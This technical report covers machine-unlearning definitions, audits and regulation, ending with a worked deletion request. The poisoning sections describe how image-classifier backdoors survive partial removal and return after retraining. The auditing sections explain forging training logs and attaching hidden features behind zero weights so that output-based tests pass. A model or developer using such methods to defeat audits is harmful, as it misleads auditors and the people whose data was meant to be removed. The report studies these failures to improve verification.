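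The attack works against any algorithm that performs this task accurately after every deletion. Every definition that retraining satisfies therefore allows this kind of leak, including deletion-as-control, which treats the pipeline as a whole. But the task is artificial, and the theorem does not show that image classifiers or language models leak in this way. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues say that some existing deletion methods may well be safe, even though the definitions do not guarantee it.

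Making all the releases jointly private would prevent the attack, but for some tasks this makes the answers much less accurate. Garg and colleagues' definition also prevents the attack, but it forbids exact sums and public message boards. Checking each release separately isn't enough. Suppose the developer publishes a random digit, 7, and after Alice's deletion publishes the last digit of the sum of 7 and Bob's number. If Bob's number is 4, the second release is 1. Each digit alone is completely random, but anyone who sees both can work out Bob's number.

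Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects only the people who remain. Let A(D) be the first output, y₁ to yₖ the deleted records, and A(D, y₁) the output after the first deletion. They call an algorithm k-undeleted-safe if a single procedure Sim, known as a simulator, satisfies the following for any dataset and any series of up to k deletions:

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yₖ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yₖ)).

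The sign ≈ means that the two sides have nearly the same distribution. Someone who has the first output and the deleted records can therefore generate all the later outputs without the developer's help, so they can learn nothing new from those outputs about the people whose records remain. Stronger versions of the definition cover attackers who choose deletions after seeing earlier outputs.

An exact sum satisfies this definition, since anyone who knows the old sum and Alice's number can subtract her number from the sum. So does a message board, because anyone can remove Alice's post from an old copy of the page. The exact median does not, because nobody could have predicted Bob's number from the first median and Alice's number.

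The developer can also add noise to a sum once and then subtract each deleted number exactly. If the noisy sum is 503.2 and Alice's number is 0.7, the next release is 502.5. Anyone who compares the two releases learns Alice's number, but the original noise still protects Bob's. The error stays the same however many people leave. If the developer also protected the people who leave, the error would grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of deletions.

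Exact deletion from a ridge regression can fail this test. Take the three points (2, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 10) again, with a total penalty of 3. Deleting (3, 10) changes the weight from 2.5 to 20/11. Suppose Alice knows both weights, the penalty and her own point, (3, 10). The formula for exact deletion is then

20/11 − 2.5 = 3 · (7.5 − 10)/A′,

so A′ = 11. Subtracting the penalty gives Σx² = 8 for the remaining points, and multiplying A′ by the new weight gives Σxy = 20. She could not have calculated either number from the first weight and her own point. When many people remain, these are only totals. If Bob were the only other person, they would give his x and y, apart from their signs.

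By design, the definition neither limits what the first release reveals nor protects the people who leave. A developer who wants to protect everyone also needs other guarantees, such as differential privacy for the first release.

### Untraining and unlearning

Privacy requests at least tell the developer which records to remove. A developer who wants a model to forget an artistic style usually has only some examples of it, and retraining without those examples may change almost nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different problems, and they define a separate reference for each:

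- Untraining a forget set F means producing a model close in distribution to A(D\F), the result of training without those particular examples.
- Unlearning a concept or behaviour means producing a model close in distribution to A(D\F_full). Here F_full contains every example of the concept in the training data, and F contains only some representative ones.

A dataset of simple shapes, with many circles and only a few stars, illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set contains two circles and one star. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because it can learn about circles from the remaining ones. It no longer recognises the star, because too few other stars remain. After unlearning, the model fails on all circles and all stars, including those outside the forget set.

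In these terms, all the certified methods are untraining methods. If F contains only ordinary examples that the model has not memorised, untraining can leave the model as it is, while unlearning requires a large change. The same is true of a model trained with differential privacy, as long as F is small. The two goals are the same when F includes every example of the concept.

Distinguishing untraining from unlearning helps interpret results that would otherwise look like failures. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the second harmful phrasing often survived, which is a correct result for untraining but a failure for unlearning the behaviour.

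F alone doesn't determine F_full. Ten photographs of Persian cats could represent Persian cats, all cats or pets, and each choice leads to a different retrained model, so the developer has to name the concept as well as supply examples. Some abilities have no natural F_full. Triantafillou and colleagues mention edge detection, which a model can learn from almost any photograph, and exclude such abilities from their definition.

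Yoon and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but they would reserve the word "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. In their view, most other goals depend on a policy, not a dataset. A request to make a model forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. The developer cannot determine from the training data which of these to remove.

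Their narrow definition can require more than refusing to answer. Suppose a developer trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and this made it better at mathematics in general. If a model retrained without that data would be worse at mathematics, a properly unlearned model has to be worse too. A model that merely refuses the original questions would keep its general improvement in mathematics, so it would not meet the definition.

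Matching the retrained model can also require less than a developer wants. A retrained model may still state a deleted fact if other documents contain it, and it may make up an answer where the original model knew the right one. Yoon and colleagues accept both results. Removing the influence of F does not guarantee that the model will be truthful or that it will never mention a subject. A developer who wants either of those has a different goal and should test for it directly.

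The two proposals differ most over hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Triantafillou and colleagues classify removing it as unlearning, with A(D\F_full) as the reference. Yoon and colleagues classify removing it as suppressing a capability. They point to WMDP, a benchmark that measures success by how many questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity a model gets wrong.

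Yoon and colleagues have the stronger case here. Suppose a developer could find and remove every document that explains how to make a certain toxin. A model retrained without them might still work out the method from ordinary chemistry textbooks. It would match A(D\F_full) and still be dangerous. The developer needs to limit what the model can help people do, and must decide how much ordinary chemistry to give up to meet that limit. The retrained model is still a useful comparison, because it shows how much of the danger came from those documents.

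### When the developer has found only some of the bad data

With data poisoning, the developer knows that A(D\F) is the wrong target but cannot build the right one. An attacker adds a backdoor to a model by putting a trigger, such as a small white patch, on some training images and giving them all the same false label. The trained model then gives that label to any image with the trigger. The developer may find only a few of the altered images, and retraining without those leaves the rest in the data.

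*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate problem for this situation. The developer knows only a fraction α of the manipulated examples. The aim is to restore the model's accuracy on the inputs the manipulation affects, without lowering it on others. The standard is a model retrained without any manipulated examples, and a method is better if it gets close to that standard with a smaller α.

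One experiment put a white-patch backdoor in 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data. Removing the known backdoored images and retraining did not help until the developer had found about 80% of the 500, so about 100 undiscovered images were enough to keep the backdoor working. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, worked with only 10% found, but it lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 8.9 percentage points.

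It also failed completely on another manipulation, in which half the cats were labelled as dogs and half the dogs as cats. Goel and colleagues suggest that the backdoor relies on a few weights, which the method can find and weaken, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many. For this manipulation, the results of retraining improved steadily as the developer found more of the wrong labels.

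Goel and colleagues note that when the known set is small and the manipulation is hard to see, the developer may be unable to use the known examples to find the others and then retrain. Attackers try to make their triggers hard to see.

In a case study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how well directly editing a model works. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with one of three triggers: a patch, a faint noise image blended into the picture, or a slight warping of the picture. The defender knew 10% of the poisoned images. Retraining on the remaining data left the attack working on 76% to 100% of triggered images, depending on the trigger.

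Their edit works on the model's activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next. It finds the directions in which the activations of the known poisoned images differ most from those of clean images, then changes the weights so the layer no longer responds to them. This reduced the attack's success rate to 1.5% for the patch, 7.8% for the blended image and 5.5% for the warp. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

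The edited model's outputs are much closer than the retrained model's to those of a model trained without the poisoned data. The same is not true of its internals, where earlier layers still detected the trigger. When the edit was in the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images brought the attack's success rate back to 97%, 100% and 76% for the three triggers, while a clean model given the same step stayed at 1% to 2%. Across all the edits, the backdoor returned after one to ten steps.

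This matters if the developer keeps training the model on the same data, because that data still contains 90% of the poisoned images. The test probably exaggerates how fast the backdoor would return, because about 6% of the images in its training step were poisoned, while an ordinary batch of 128 from this dataset would contain only about one poisoned image.

The case study separates three aims. Retraining on D\F removes the influence of the known images but leaves the backdoor in place. The edit stops most attacks but leaves the model prone to relearning the trigger. To get a model that both behaves and relearns like a clean one, the developer has to find the other poisoned images. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that searching for them and then retraining beat the edit for two of the three triggers, but this required a full training run.

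### Which reference does each purpose need?

In the table, F is the set of examples the developer has identified, and F_full includes all other examples of the same concept or manipulation in the training data.

| Purpose | Reference | What retraining on D\F can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using one person's data | Models retrained on D\F | Nothing, if requests don't depend on published models |
| Honour requests that a published model prompted | A procedure that never saw the record or the requests it prompted | Traces of the record in who else left |
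| Hide who asked from people with the old model | Releases that would look nearly the same if the record had never been there | The difference between the old and new models |
| Protect the people who remain | What an observer could work out from the first release and the deleted records | New information about people who never asked for deletion |
| Remove data used without permission | Models retrained on D\F, with any loss of ability that follows | Nothing |
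| Repair a model when all the bad data is known | Models retrained on D\F | Nothing |
| Repair a model when only some of the bad data is known | Models retrained on D\F_full, or correct behaviour on affected inputs if the developer cannot find the rest | The undiscovered examples |
| Remove a concept or artistic style | Models retrained on D\F_full | Other examples of the concept |
| Remove hazardous knowledge | A stated limit on what the model can help people do, with D\F_full as a comparison | Knowledge that the model can work out from harmless data |
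| Prevent a model from stating certain facts | A rule about its outputs | Other sources of the same facts |

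## How can anyone check that the target was met?

A developer who has chosen a reference still has to show that the unlearned model matches it. The weights alone can't prove this, because training can produce the same weights with or without the deleted data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a developer could exploit this and concludes that an auditor has to check the procedure that produced the model.

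### Forging a training log

Each step of ordinary neural-network training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. For example, a model might have one weight θ, a loss of ½(z − θ)² on each example z, and a learning rate of 0.1. If θ starts at 0, a batch containing 2 and 6 moves it to 0.4, and so does a batch containing 3 and 5. A developer who used 2 and 6 can claim to have used 3 and 5, and nobody can tell from the weight whether 6 was ever in the training data.

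An auditor might therefore ask for a log of the training run, with the weights wₜ saved before each step and the batch xₜ used in it. The auditor repeats every step and accepts the log if

‖wₜ₊₁ − g(wₜ, xₜ)‖ ≤ ε

each time. Here g is the training update, and ε allows for rounding differences between computers. To cheat, the developer keeps all the saved weights from the original run. They replace only the batches that contained the deleted example, choosing new ones that give nearly the same update. The log passes, although the developer has neither retrained the model nor changed it. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

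Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. Let b be the batch size and σ² the largest total variance of one example's update. If the developer has many replacement batches to choose from, the chance of forging a log of m steps with an error of at most 2ε per step is at least about

(1 − σ²/(bε²))ᵐ.

If σ²/ε² is 10 and the log has 1,000 steps, the formula guarantees a chance of only 0.004% with batches of 1,000, but 99% with batches of a million. Thudi and colleagues also prove that for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that a completely different dataset can forge. The proof assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and keep collecting data from the same source. It does not show that the developer's own dataset can be forged at its actual size.

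They therefore tested forging on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For each step that had used a given image, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the error was about one millionth. It stayed below one ten-thousandth when they drew only from a fixed set of 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

Even an error of one millionth may not be small compared with the effect that the log is supposed to rule out. At the learning rate used in the experiments, 0.01, one image in a batch of 1,000 changes the weights by only 0.00001 times its gradient. Forging would let the developer keep the old model, but it may not save computation. An epoch has 60 batches of this size, so trying more than 60 replacements for each affected step takes more gradient steps than retraining.

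Forging defeats the looser standard that the model must be one that retraining could have produced. Thudi and colleagues write that it invalidates existing approaches to approximate unlearning, but that is too strong for (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares how often two procedures produce each kind of model and doesn't rely on one set of weights as proof. Forging also limits what a certificate can show, because the proof behind a certificate holds only if the developer ran the certified algorithm, and the released weights don't reveal whether they did.

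Forging depends on choosing batches freely, so a developer who committed to the dataset and the random seed before training could not substitute other batches afterwards. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which the developer supplies evidence that a particular program ran on particular inputs. But evidence about the training steps doesn't cover the decisions behind them. If the developer tuned the learning rate on the deleted data, the log contains only the resulting value, such as 0.01. The developer would also have to prove how they chose that value.

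### Comparing many models with many retrained ones

Researchers usually test an unlearning procedure by running it many times and comparing the results with many retrained models. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how this was done for a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. The 1,121 teams had to remove some people's photographs from a model that estimates age from faces, in about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

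For each forgotten photograph, the organisers recorded how confident each unlearned and each retrained model was in the correct answer. They then searched for the cut-offs that best separated the two groups. Suppose a cut-off mistakes a share p of the unlearned models for retrained ones, and a share q of the retrained models for unlearned ones. The estimate of ε for that photograph is

max( ln((1 − δ − p)/q), ln((1 − δ − q)/p) ).

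If p is 10%, q is 20% and δ is negligible, the estimate is ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08. If the cut-off does no better than guessing, p and q add up to one and the estimate is zero. The organisers gave each photograph points that halved with every 0.5 increase in ε. They averaged the points and lowered the score of any method whose models were less accurate than retrained ones.

Apart from sampling error, this method gives a lower limit on the true ε, because a stronger attack might separate the models better. It also can't detect rare failures. The competition used 512 models of each kind, so the smallest nonzero error rate was 1/512, and the largest ε it could measure was about ln(512), or 6.2. For a δ of 0.00001, 512 models are far too few to check whether the target was met.

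Georgiev and colleagues use fewer models. Their measure, KL divergence of margins (KLoM), compares how strongly models favour the correct class for an input x. They sort the margins of 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models into 20 bins and calculate

KLoM(x) = Σ p_b · ln(p_b / q_b),

where p_b is the share of retrained models in bin b and q_b is the share of unlearned models. If the retrained models split evenly between two bins and the unlearned models split 90 to 10, the score is 0.51. An empty bin counts as 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero, so the worst possible score is about 11.5. Even a perfect method will usually score above zero. For example, a bin with one retrained model and no unlearned ones adds 0.07 by chance.

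KLoM corrects a weakness of an earlier test, U-LiRA, which measures how well forgotten examples can be distinguished from examples the model never saw. A model that gives the same output for every input passes U-LiRA perfectly, much as the all-zero model satisfies one definition of certified unlearning. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradient ascent could get a nearly perfect U-LiRA score just by lowering the model's accuracy by 20%. KLoM would penalise this because retrained models are more accurate.

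The table shows how many runs each test needs for one unlearning method and one forget set.

| Test | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, as run in 2023 | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| Competition, full version with 20 repeats | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| KLoM | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Reusing one original model saved the organisers about half of the training runs, but it underestimated the score of one leading entry, which added no noise of its own. The studies of training seeds described earlier suggest this would happen. The other ways the organisers tried to save computation changed the ranking of methods little.

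Every version of the check takes far more computation than retraining once. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning unless good results on one forget set carry over to others. Georgiev and colleagues found that most methods are highly sensitive to the forget set. They used KLoM to choose the settings of competing methods separately for each forget set, which a developer with a new request and no retrained models cannot do.

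### Would a retrained model pass the test?

Developers usually want to know whether one particular model met the target. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) designed tests for this and checked whether a correctly retrained model would pass them.

The experiment used nine open language models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and five seeds for each, making 45 combinations. In each combination, the model was trained further on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget and four to retain. The reference model received the same training without the four facts to forget. Five unlearning methods with various settings then produced 820 unlearned models.

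Researchers often judge unlearned models by comparing them with the reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung also tested paraphrases that neither stage had used. On these paraphrases, models that had looked adequate on the familiar phrasings had a loss 2.82 nats lower than for facts they had never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability. The models therefore retained much of the information that they appeared to have lost. Methods that raised the loss on particular phrasings mostly suppressed only those phrasings. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research study, likewise found that passing standard tests does not mean the information is resistant to recovery.

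Yang and Yeung's original certificate had three conditions:

- On paraphrases, the model must not find the forgotten facts easier to predict than similar facts it has never seen.
- Its loss on the retained facts must be at most 0.5 nats.
- After relearning the forgotten facts, it must be within 0.5 nats of the original model on retained facts and ordinary text. Lasting damage from unlearning would show up here.

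Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models met all three conditions. But the retrained reference met them in only 1 of the 45 combinations, so the low pass rate is weak evidence about the unlearning methods.

The reference passed the paraphrase test in 43 combinations, but met the limit on retained facts in only 11 and the relearning limit in 7. These two limits were too strict for the task. Even the original model, which had trained on the retained facts, had a median loss of 1.20 nats on them and met that limit in only four combinations. It also failed the relearning test in 31 combinations. It had forgotten nothing, but extra training changes any model somewhat.

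Retraining is also noisy. Yang and Yeung retrained the reference model three times in one combination from each family and compared the losses on individual facts. The 90th percentile of the differences ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. If two retrained models can differ by this much, a smaller difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one is not evidence that unlearning failed.

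They then set new limits relative to the reference's scores, with the noise in each family as the tolerance. Under these limits, 38 unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 combinations. However, 29 of them came from the Qwen family, where the tolerance of 2.92 nats lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 19. With a tolerance of 0.82 nats for every family, only four models passed. A certificate like this is easiest to get where retraining is least reproducible. Three runs per family are also too few to measure the noise well.

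In those 15 combinations, the models that the new certificate selected were on average 0.80 nats from the reference on paraphrases of the forgotten facts, while the models that looked best on familiar phrasings were 5.17 nats away. The first distance is small partly because the certificate selects for closeness on paraphrases, but the second is still fair evidence against the usual comparison on familiar phrasings.

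A test can also be too small to reject anything. With four forgotten facts and four unseen ones, there are 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Testing 20 models at once at the 5% level requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so the test could not reject any model, no matter how much the model retained. With 16 unseen facts instead of four, there are 4,845 ways to divide the ranks, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models.

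The new limits require a retrained reference, which a developer who needs unlearning usually lacks. The paraphrase test needs only the original base model and some unseen facts, but it fails when the model can guess the forgotten answers. A retrained model's loss on TOFU's invented authors was about 0.5 to 2 nats for the forgotten answers and about 8 for new questions, so the test rejected every unlearned model. Yang and Yeung prove that without a reference, no rule using only these measurements can always choose correctly if it can't distinguish guessable facts from unguessable ones.

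*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes testing for statistical independence instead of using the reference. It proves that independence, together with a limit on lost usefulness, implies approximate unlearning.

### What outputs cannot show

Yang and Yeung also tried to cheat their own tests. They took the model that still contained all the facts and subtracted 10 from its scores for the words in the answers to be forgotten. In 12 of the 45 combinations, this model passed every test that uses only outputs.

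Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of outputs can rule out hidden knowledge in general. Suppose g is a model retrained without the forget set, and f is the original. The last hidden layer of g computes features h_g, and output weights V turn them into scores. Build a new model with the features of both,

features: [h_g, h_f]; output weights: [V, 0].

Because their weights are zero, the features from f never affect the scores, so the new model gives exactly the same outputs as g on every input. It therefore passes KLoM, the competition's test and any other comparison of outputs. But anyone who can read its hidden layer can recover everything that the last hidden layer of f contained.

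No honest developer would build this model by accident. A more realistic case is a classifier whose developer has deleted the output for one class. It never predicts that class, so its accuracy on the forgotten examples is zero, but its hidden layers are unchanged.

Outputs can be enough if the auditor knows the structure of the model. For a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the two weights, so they reveal the whole model. Outputs don't give the auditor this assurance for a neural network whose hidden layers the auditor has not seen.

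Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore compare hidden layers with those of retrained models. At each layer, they train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations, for example to separate forgotten examples from retained ones. If R(f) is the probe's score on the unlearned model, and R̄ is its average score on several retrained models with different seeds, then

ProbeGap = |R(f) − R̄|.

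The probe's score on the unlearned model should be close to its scores on the retrained models, not zero. A network trained without handwritten 3s still responds to their curves, so a probe can often pick them out. A much higher score than the retrained models' suggests that the developer has hidden the data, and a much lower one suggests that unlearning removed more than retraining would.

In one study, researchers tried 14 methods for making a small network forget the digit 3 and compared the results with five retrained networks. Almost every method reduced accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, so their outputs were hardly distinguishable, but probes of the networks' activations did show differences. Deleting the output for 3 left every probe score unchanged. After gradient-based unlearning, a new output layer relearned the digit better than it did on retrained networks. Edits that removed particular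 directions from the activations left less information about the digit than retraining did. But after one such edit, a probe explained 1.4% of the variance at the edited layer and 46% one layer later, so the researchers report results for every layer.

No heuristic method stayed within the range of the five retrained networks on every probe. But a sixth retrained network would fall outside the range of the other five a third of the time on any one probe, so a narrow miss is weak evidence that unlearning failed. A small ProbeGap is also weak evidence that it succeeded, because a different kind of probe might still detect the data.

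If a developer promises only that a chatbot will not state certain facts, and never releases the weights, hidden knowledge does no harm as long as it doesn't affect the outputs. The developer still has to consider untested inputs, and paraphrases are an obvious source of failures.

The answer changes if others receive the weights or the developer keeps training the model, since more training can bring hidden knowledge back, as it did with the backdoor. It also changes if the developer has promised to stop keeping someone's data. Certified unlearning compares whole models, and retraining would never produce a network with the old features attached, so such a network does not meet the definition.

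### Testing against a full-pipeline rerun

The reference models in these tests are normally trained with fixed settings. Georgiev and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 model for 24 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule and weight decay. Yang and Yeung replayed the same training without the forgotten facts. A good score therefore means that a model resembles one retrained with fixed settings.

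Such a test would miss the failure that Suriyakumar and Wilson found. In their ten-point example, unlearning and retraining with the old penalty both give the model 0, so the KLoM between them is zero. Retuning the penalty gives −0.1 instead. If the bins are narrow enough to separate 0 from −0.1, comparing the unlearned model with this rerun gives the worst possible score.

KLoM can use either reference. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary, since any distribution of useful models that does not depend on the forget set will do. Strictly speaking, retraining with fixed settings fails this condition whenever the forget set influenced those settings.

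To test against a full-pipeline rerun, the developer needs a version of the pipeline that can take a dataset and automatically build the tokenizer, filter the data, tune the settings and apply the stopping rule. The developer must remove the forget set from the training data, the validation data and the filter's guide examples, and must still have the pages that the original filter rejected. The test doesn't cover decisions that people made by judgement.

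With eight penalties and ten-fold cross-validation, each reference then takes 81 training runs, so 100 references take 8,100. The 100 original models must also be tuned separately, because tuning may select different settings with different seeds. That brings the total to 16,200 runs, compared with 200 for the usual version of KLoM. A scaled-down pipeline would take less computation, but it might lead to different choices from the real one. One rerun per request is enough only if the pipeline has no randomness, as was the case for the written models.

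Random forget sets are a poor choice for this test because most deletions leave the settings unchanged. The developer should include forget sets that are known to change a setting, such as a planted source that adds a token to the vocabulary. They should also compare the reruns with fixed-setting models. If the reruns differ from the fixed-setting models no more than two groups of reruns differ from each other, keeping the old settings made no detectable difference for that forget set.

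If the rerun has a different tokenizer, the developer has to compare the probabilities of whole answers rather than single tokens. Comparing layer by layer also becomes difficult if the rerun selects a network with a different number of layers.

A developer who lacks the compute for any of this can still rebuild the tokenizer and the filter without the forget set, which takes little computation compared with training a language model. If the vocabulary or the selected pages change, fixed-setting retraining would use different inputs from a full-pipeline rerun. Even if neither changes, the forget set may still have affected tuning or any later choice.

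## How should a developer write the target down?

An auditor can compare a model with a full-pipeline rerun or with fixed-setting retraining, but needs to know which one the developer promised. Many deletion requests rest on legal rights, so a developer might hope the law specifies which one to promise.

### What authorities ask for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data "without undue delay". They can do so if, for example, they have withdrawn consent or the company used the data unlawfully. The article does not mention trained models, so regulators first have to decide whether a model contains anyone's personal data.

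The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national data protection regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) counts a model as anonymous if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about anyone in the training data, from the weights or through queries, is "insignificant". If a developer can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful.

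This test concerns what a model reveals, so it can give a different result from a comparison with a retrained model. If another site has copied Alice's address, a model retrained without her web page could still state the address and fail the EDPB's test. A model whose learning rate depended on her page may differ from a full-pipeline rerun, but a learning rate such as 0.00002 is very unlikely to reveal anything about her.

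When a developer has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The EDPB adds that regulators may consider whether retraining would fix the problem, but it does not say which settings the developer should keep. It also recommends techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data, although Yoon and colleagues would count only removal as unlearning.

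The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete models. The FTC alleged that the company turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The final settlement (FTC, 2021) required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models it had built with users' pictures. According to the JOLT Digest of a Harvard law journal, Everalbum also had to delete the numerical face data it had derived from photos of users who had not agreed to face recognition.

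The Everalbum order, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" users' biometric information. Read literally, "in part" would include a model that never trained on the photos if engineers chose its learning rate by testing on them. The order needs no counterfactual target because the company has to delete the model, not repair it. But the definition does not mention settings, so it is unclear whether the company could have reused the old learning rate in a new model.

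Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its work on AI from 2021 to 2025, with chapters on transparency, the right to object and data minimisation but none on erasure. The document describes a voluntary process in which the regulator tries to influence a product before the company starts processing data. That would be a good time to agree on a deletion target, since a developer can't log a training run after it has finished.

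In October 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced commitments from ten AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists what the ICO expects of developers: a lawful basis for training on personal data, meaningful transparency, a way for people to exercise their rights, and safeguards that materially reduce risk. According to *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (Privacy Laws & Business), the ICO also acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" to complying with the law and said it was raising them with the government.

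The disagreement behind that admission had already appeared in responses that the ICO summarised in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. Developers mostly argued that retraining to erase someone's influence would be impractical, and proposed filtering the model's outputs instead. Civil society groups replied that developers who could not respect people's rights were acting unlawfully and had to retrain. The ICO itself thought that machine unlearning had not yet proved feasible in practice, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025).

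Article 17, the EDPB's list of remedies and the Everalbum definition all leave the counterfactual model unspecified. So do the UK commitments in these reports, which concern transparency, people's rights and safeguards. A developer who promises to retrain therefore has to specify the target.

### The fields of a specification

This report derives the nine fields below from the definitions and failures in earlier sections; they are not a published standard. Each field specifies a choice that can change the retrained model or what it means for an unlearned model to match it.

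| Field | What the developer has to state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the data has to go, and what its removal should achieve |
| Forget set and derived data | The records, plus any copies, summaries, labels or synthetic text made from them |
| Pipeline boundary | Which steps and which earlier models the promise covers |
| Decisions | Which choices stay as they were, which the developer will make again, and by what rule |
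| Stage order | The order of the training runs, and any rule that could change it |
| Step budget and randomness | Epochs or steps, how to fill gaps in batches, the learning-rate schedule and the seeds |
| Observers | Who can see which releases, and whether they see outputs or weights |
| Closeness and tolerance | How to measure the distance from the reference, and how much distance is acceptable |
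| Evidence | What the developer will keep so that someone else can check all of this |

The purpose comes first because it determines the reference, as the earlier table of purposes showed. If a developer leaves out one of the technical fields, the training code will determine it anyway. For example, if a configuration file sets three epochs, removing records will shorten the run.

How much testing is enough depends partly on who can observe the model. The EDPB expects regulators to ask for different levels of testing for a public model than for one that only employees can use. It also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

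For closeness, Yoon and colleagues give a general form,

Dist(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ,

where τ is the tolerance and Dist can compare either weights or behaviour. To compare behaviour, the developer also has to specify the prompts and the decoding rule, which is how the system turns the model's probabilities into text. Suppose that, when someone asks for a deleted phone number, the unlearned model gives that number a probability of 10% and retrained models give it practically none. If the system always picks the most likely answer, neither model will ever state the number and the distance is zero. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, the unlearned model will state the number one time in ten. The weights are the same in both cases.

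The evidence also has legal weight. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that a developer took effective measures to make a model anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has failed its duty of accountability. The EDPB lists risk assessments, the measures taken for each data source and at each stage, and proof of resistance to attacks. A developer could supply all of these without recording how it chose the learning rate. To make a rerun possible, it also needs to record the candidate settings, their scores and the rule for choosing between them. Jameson finds in *Mind the gap* that EU and UK guidance broadly align but differ in documentation requirements, so a developer that operates in both places has to check its records against each.

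Such records can conflict with the deletion, because a company can't keep Maya's messages to prove that it no longer uses them. It can identify conversations in the log by random numbers and keep a separate table that links those numbers to customers. When a customer leaves, the company deletes their rows from the table.

### One customer's request

Maya is a customer of a phone company that runs a support chatbot. The company starts from a language model pretrained on web text. It tunes this model on 50,000 customer conversations for three epochs, in batches of 50, which makes 3,000 steps. It tries four learning rates and keeps the one with the lowest loss on another 2,000 conversations. Finally, it aligns the model using examples of good and bad replies.

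Maya asks the company to delete her data. Five of her conversations were in the training set and one was among the 2,000 held-out conversations. Staff also based 12 alignment examples on one of her complaints. Suppose one tuning run takes 100 processor-hours and alignment takes 40.

| Field | Entry for Maya's request |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop using Maya's conversations. Hiding the fact that she asked is not a goal. |
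| Forget set and derived data | Six conversations, 12 alignment examples and any stored summaries of them |
| Pipeline boundary | Tuning, the choice of learning rate, and alignment |
| Decisions | The four candidate rates and the alignment settings stay fixed. The choice among the four rates depends on the target. |
| Stage order | Tuning, then alignment |
| Step budget and randomness | 3,000 tuning steps in the original batches, with gaps; a new seed, recorded before training |
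| Observers | The public sees replies from the old and new models; only staff see the weights |
| Closeness and tolerance | Exact retraining, so no tolerance for error in the training itself |
| Evidence | Code, settings, batch order, seeds, the scores of all four rates, and the identifiers of the remaining conversations |

The boundary can leave out pretraining because the company used no customer conversations before tuning. That would change if the company had picked the best of several pretrained models by testing them on the held-out conversations, because Maya's conversations might have affected the choice. The entry also covers only her conversations with the company. If she has posted reviews under her own name, the pretrained model may contain information from them, and the company has to tell her that this deletion does not include them.

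A replay with the original seed would be easier to audit, but it would also make it easier for anyone who obtained both sets of weights to compare them and learn about Maya. A new seed probably makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Three targets and what they cost

The one unsettled entry is the learning rate. Suppose the best two rates, A and B, had total losses of 3,042.0 and 3,042.4 on the held-out conversations, so the company chose A. Maya's held-out conversation contributed 2.0 to the total for A and 2.5 to the total for B. Without it, the totals are 3,040.0 and 3,039.9, and B wins. (This ignores the small effect of her five training conversations on the scores.)

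Fixed-setting retraining keeps rate A and takes 140 processor-hours for one tuning run and one alignment run. A full-pipeline rerun tries all four rates again, takes 440 processor-hours, and releases a model trained with rate B. Customers would hardly notice the difference between the two models. But the old rate can expose Maya to someone who knows the other 1,999 held-out conversations and can repeat the company's tests, as the old penalty did in the ten-point example.

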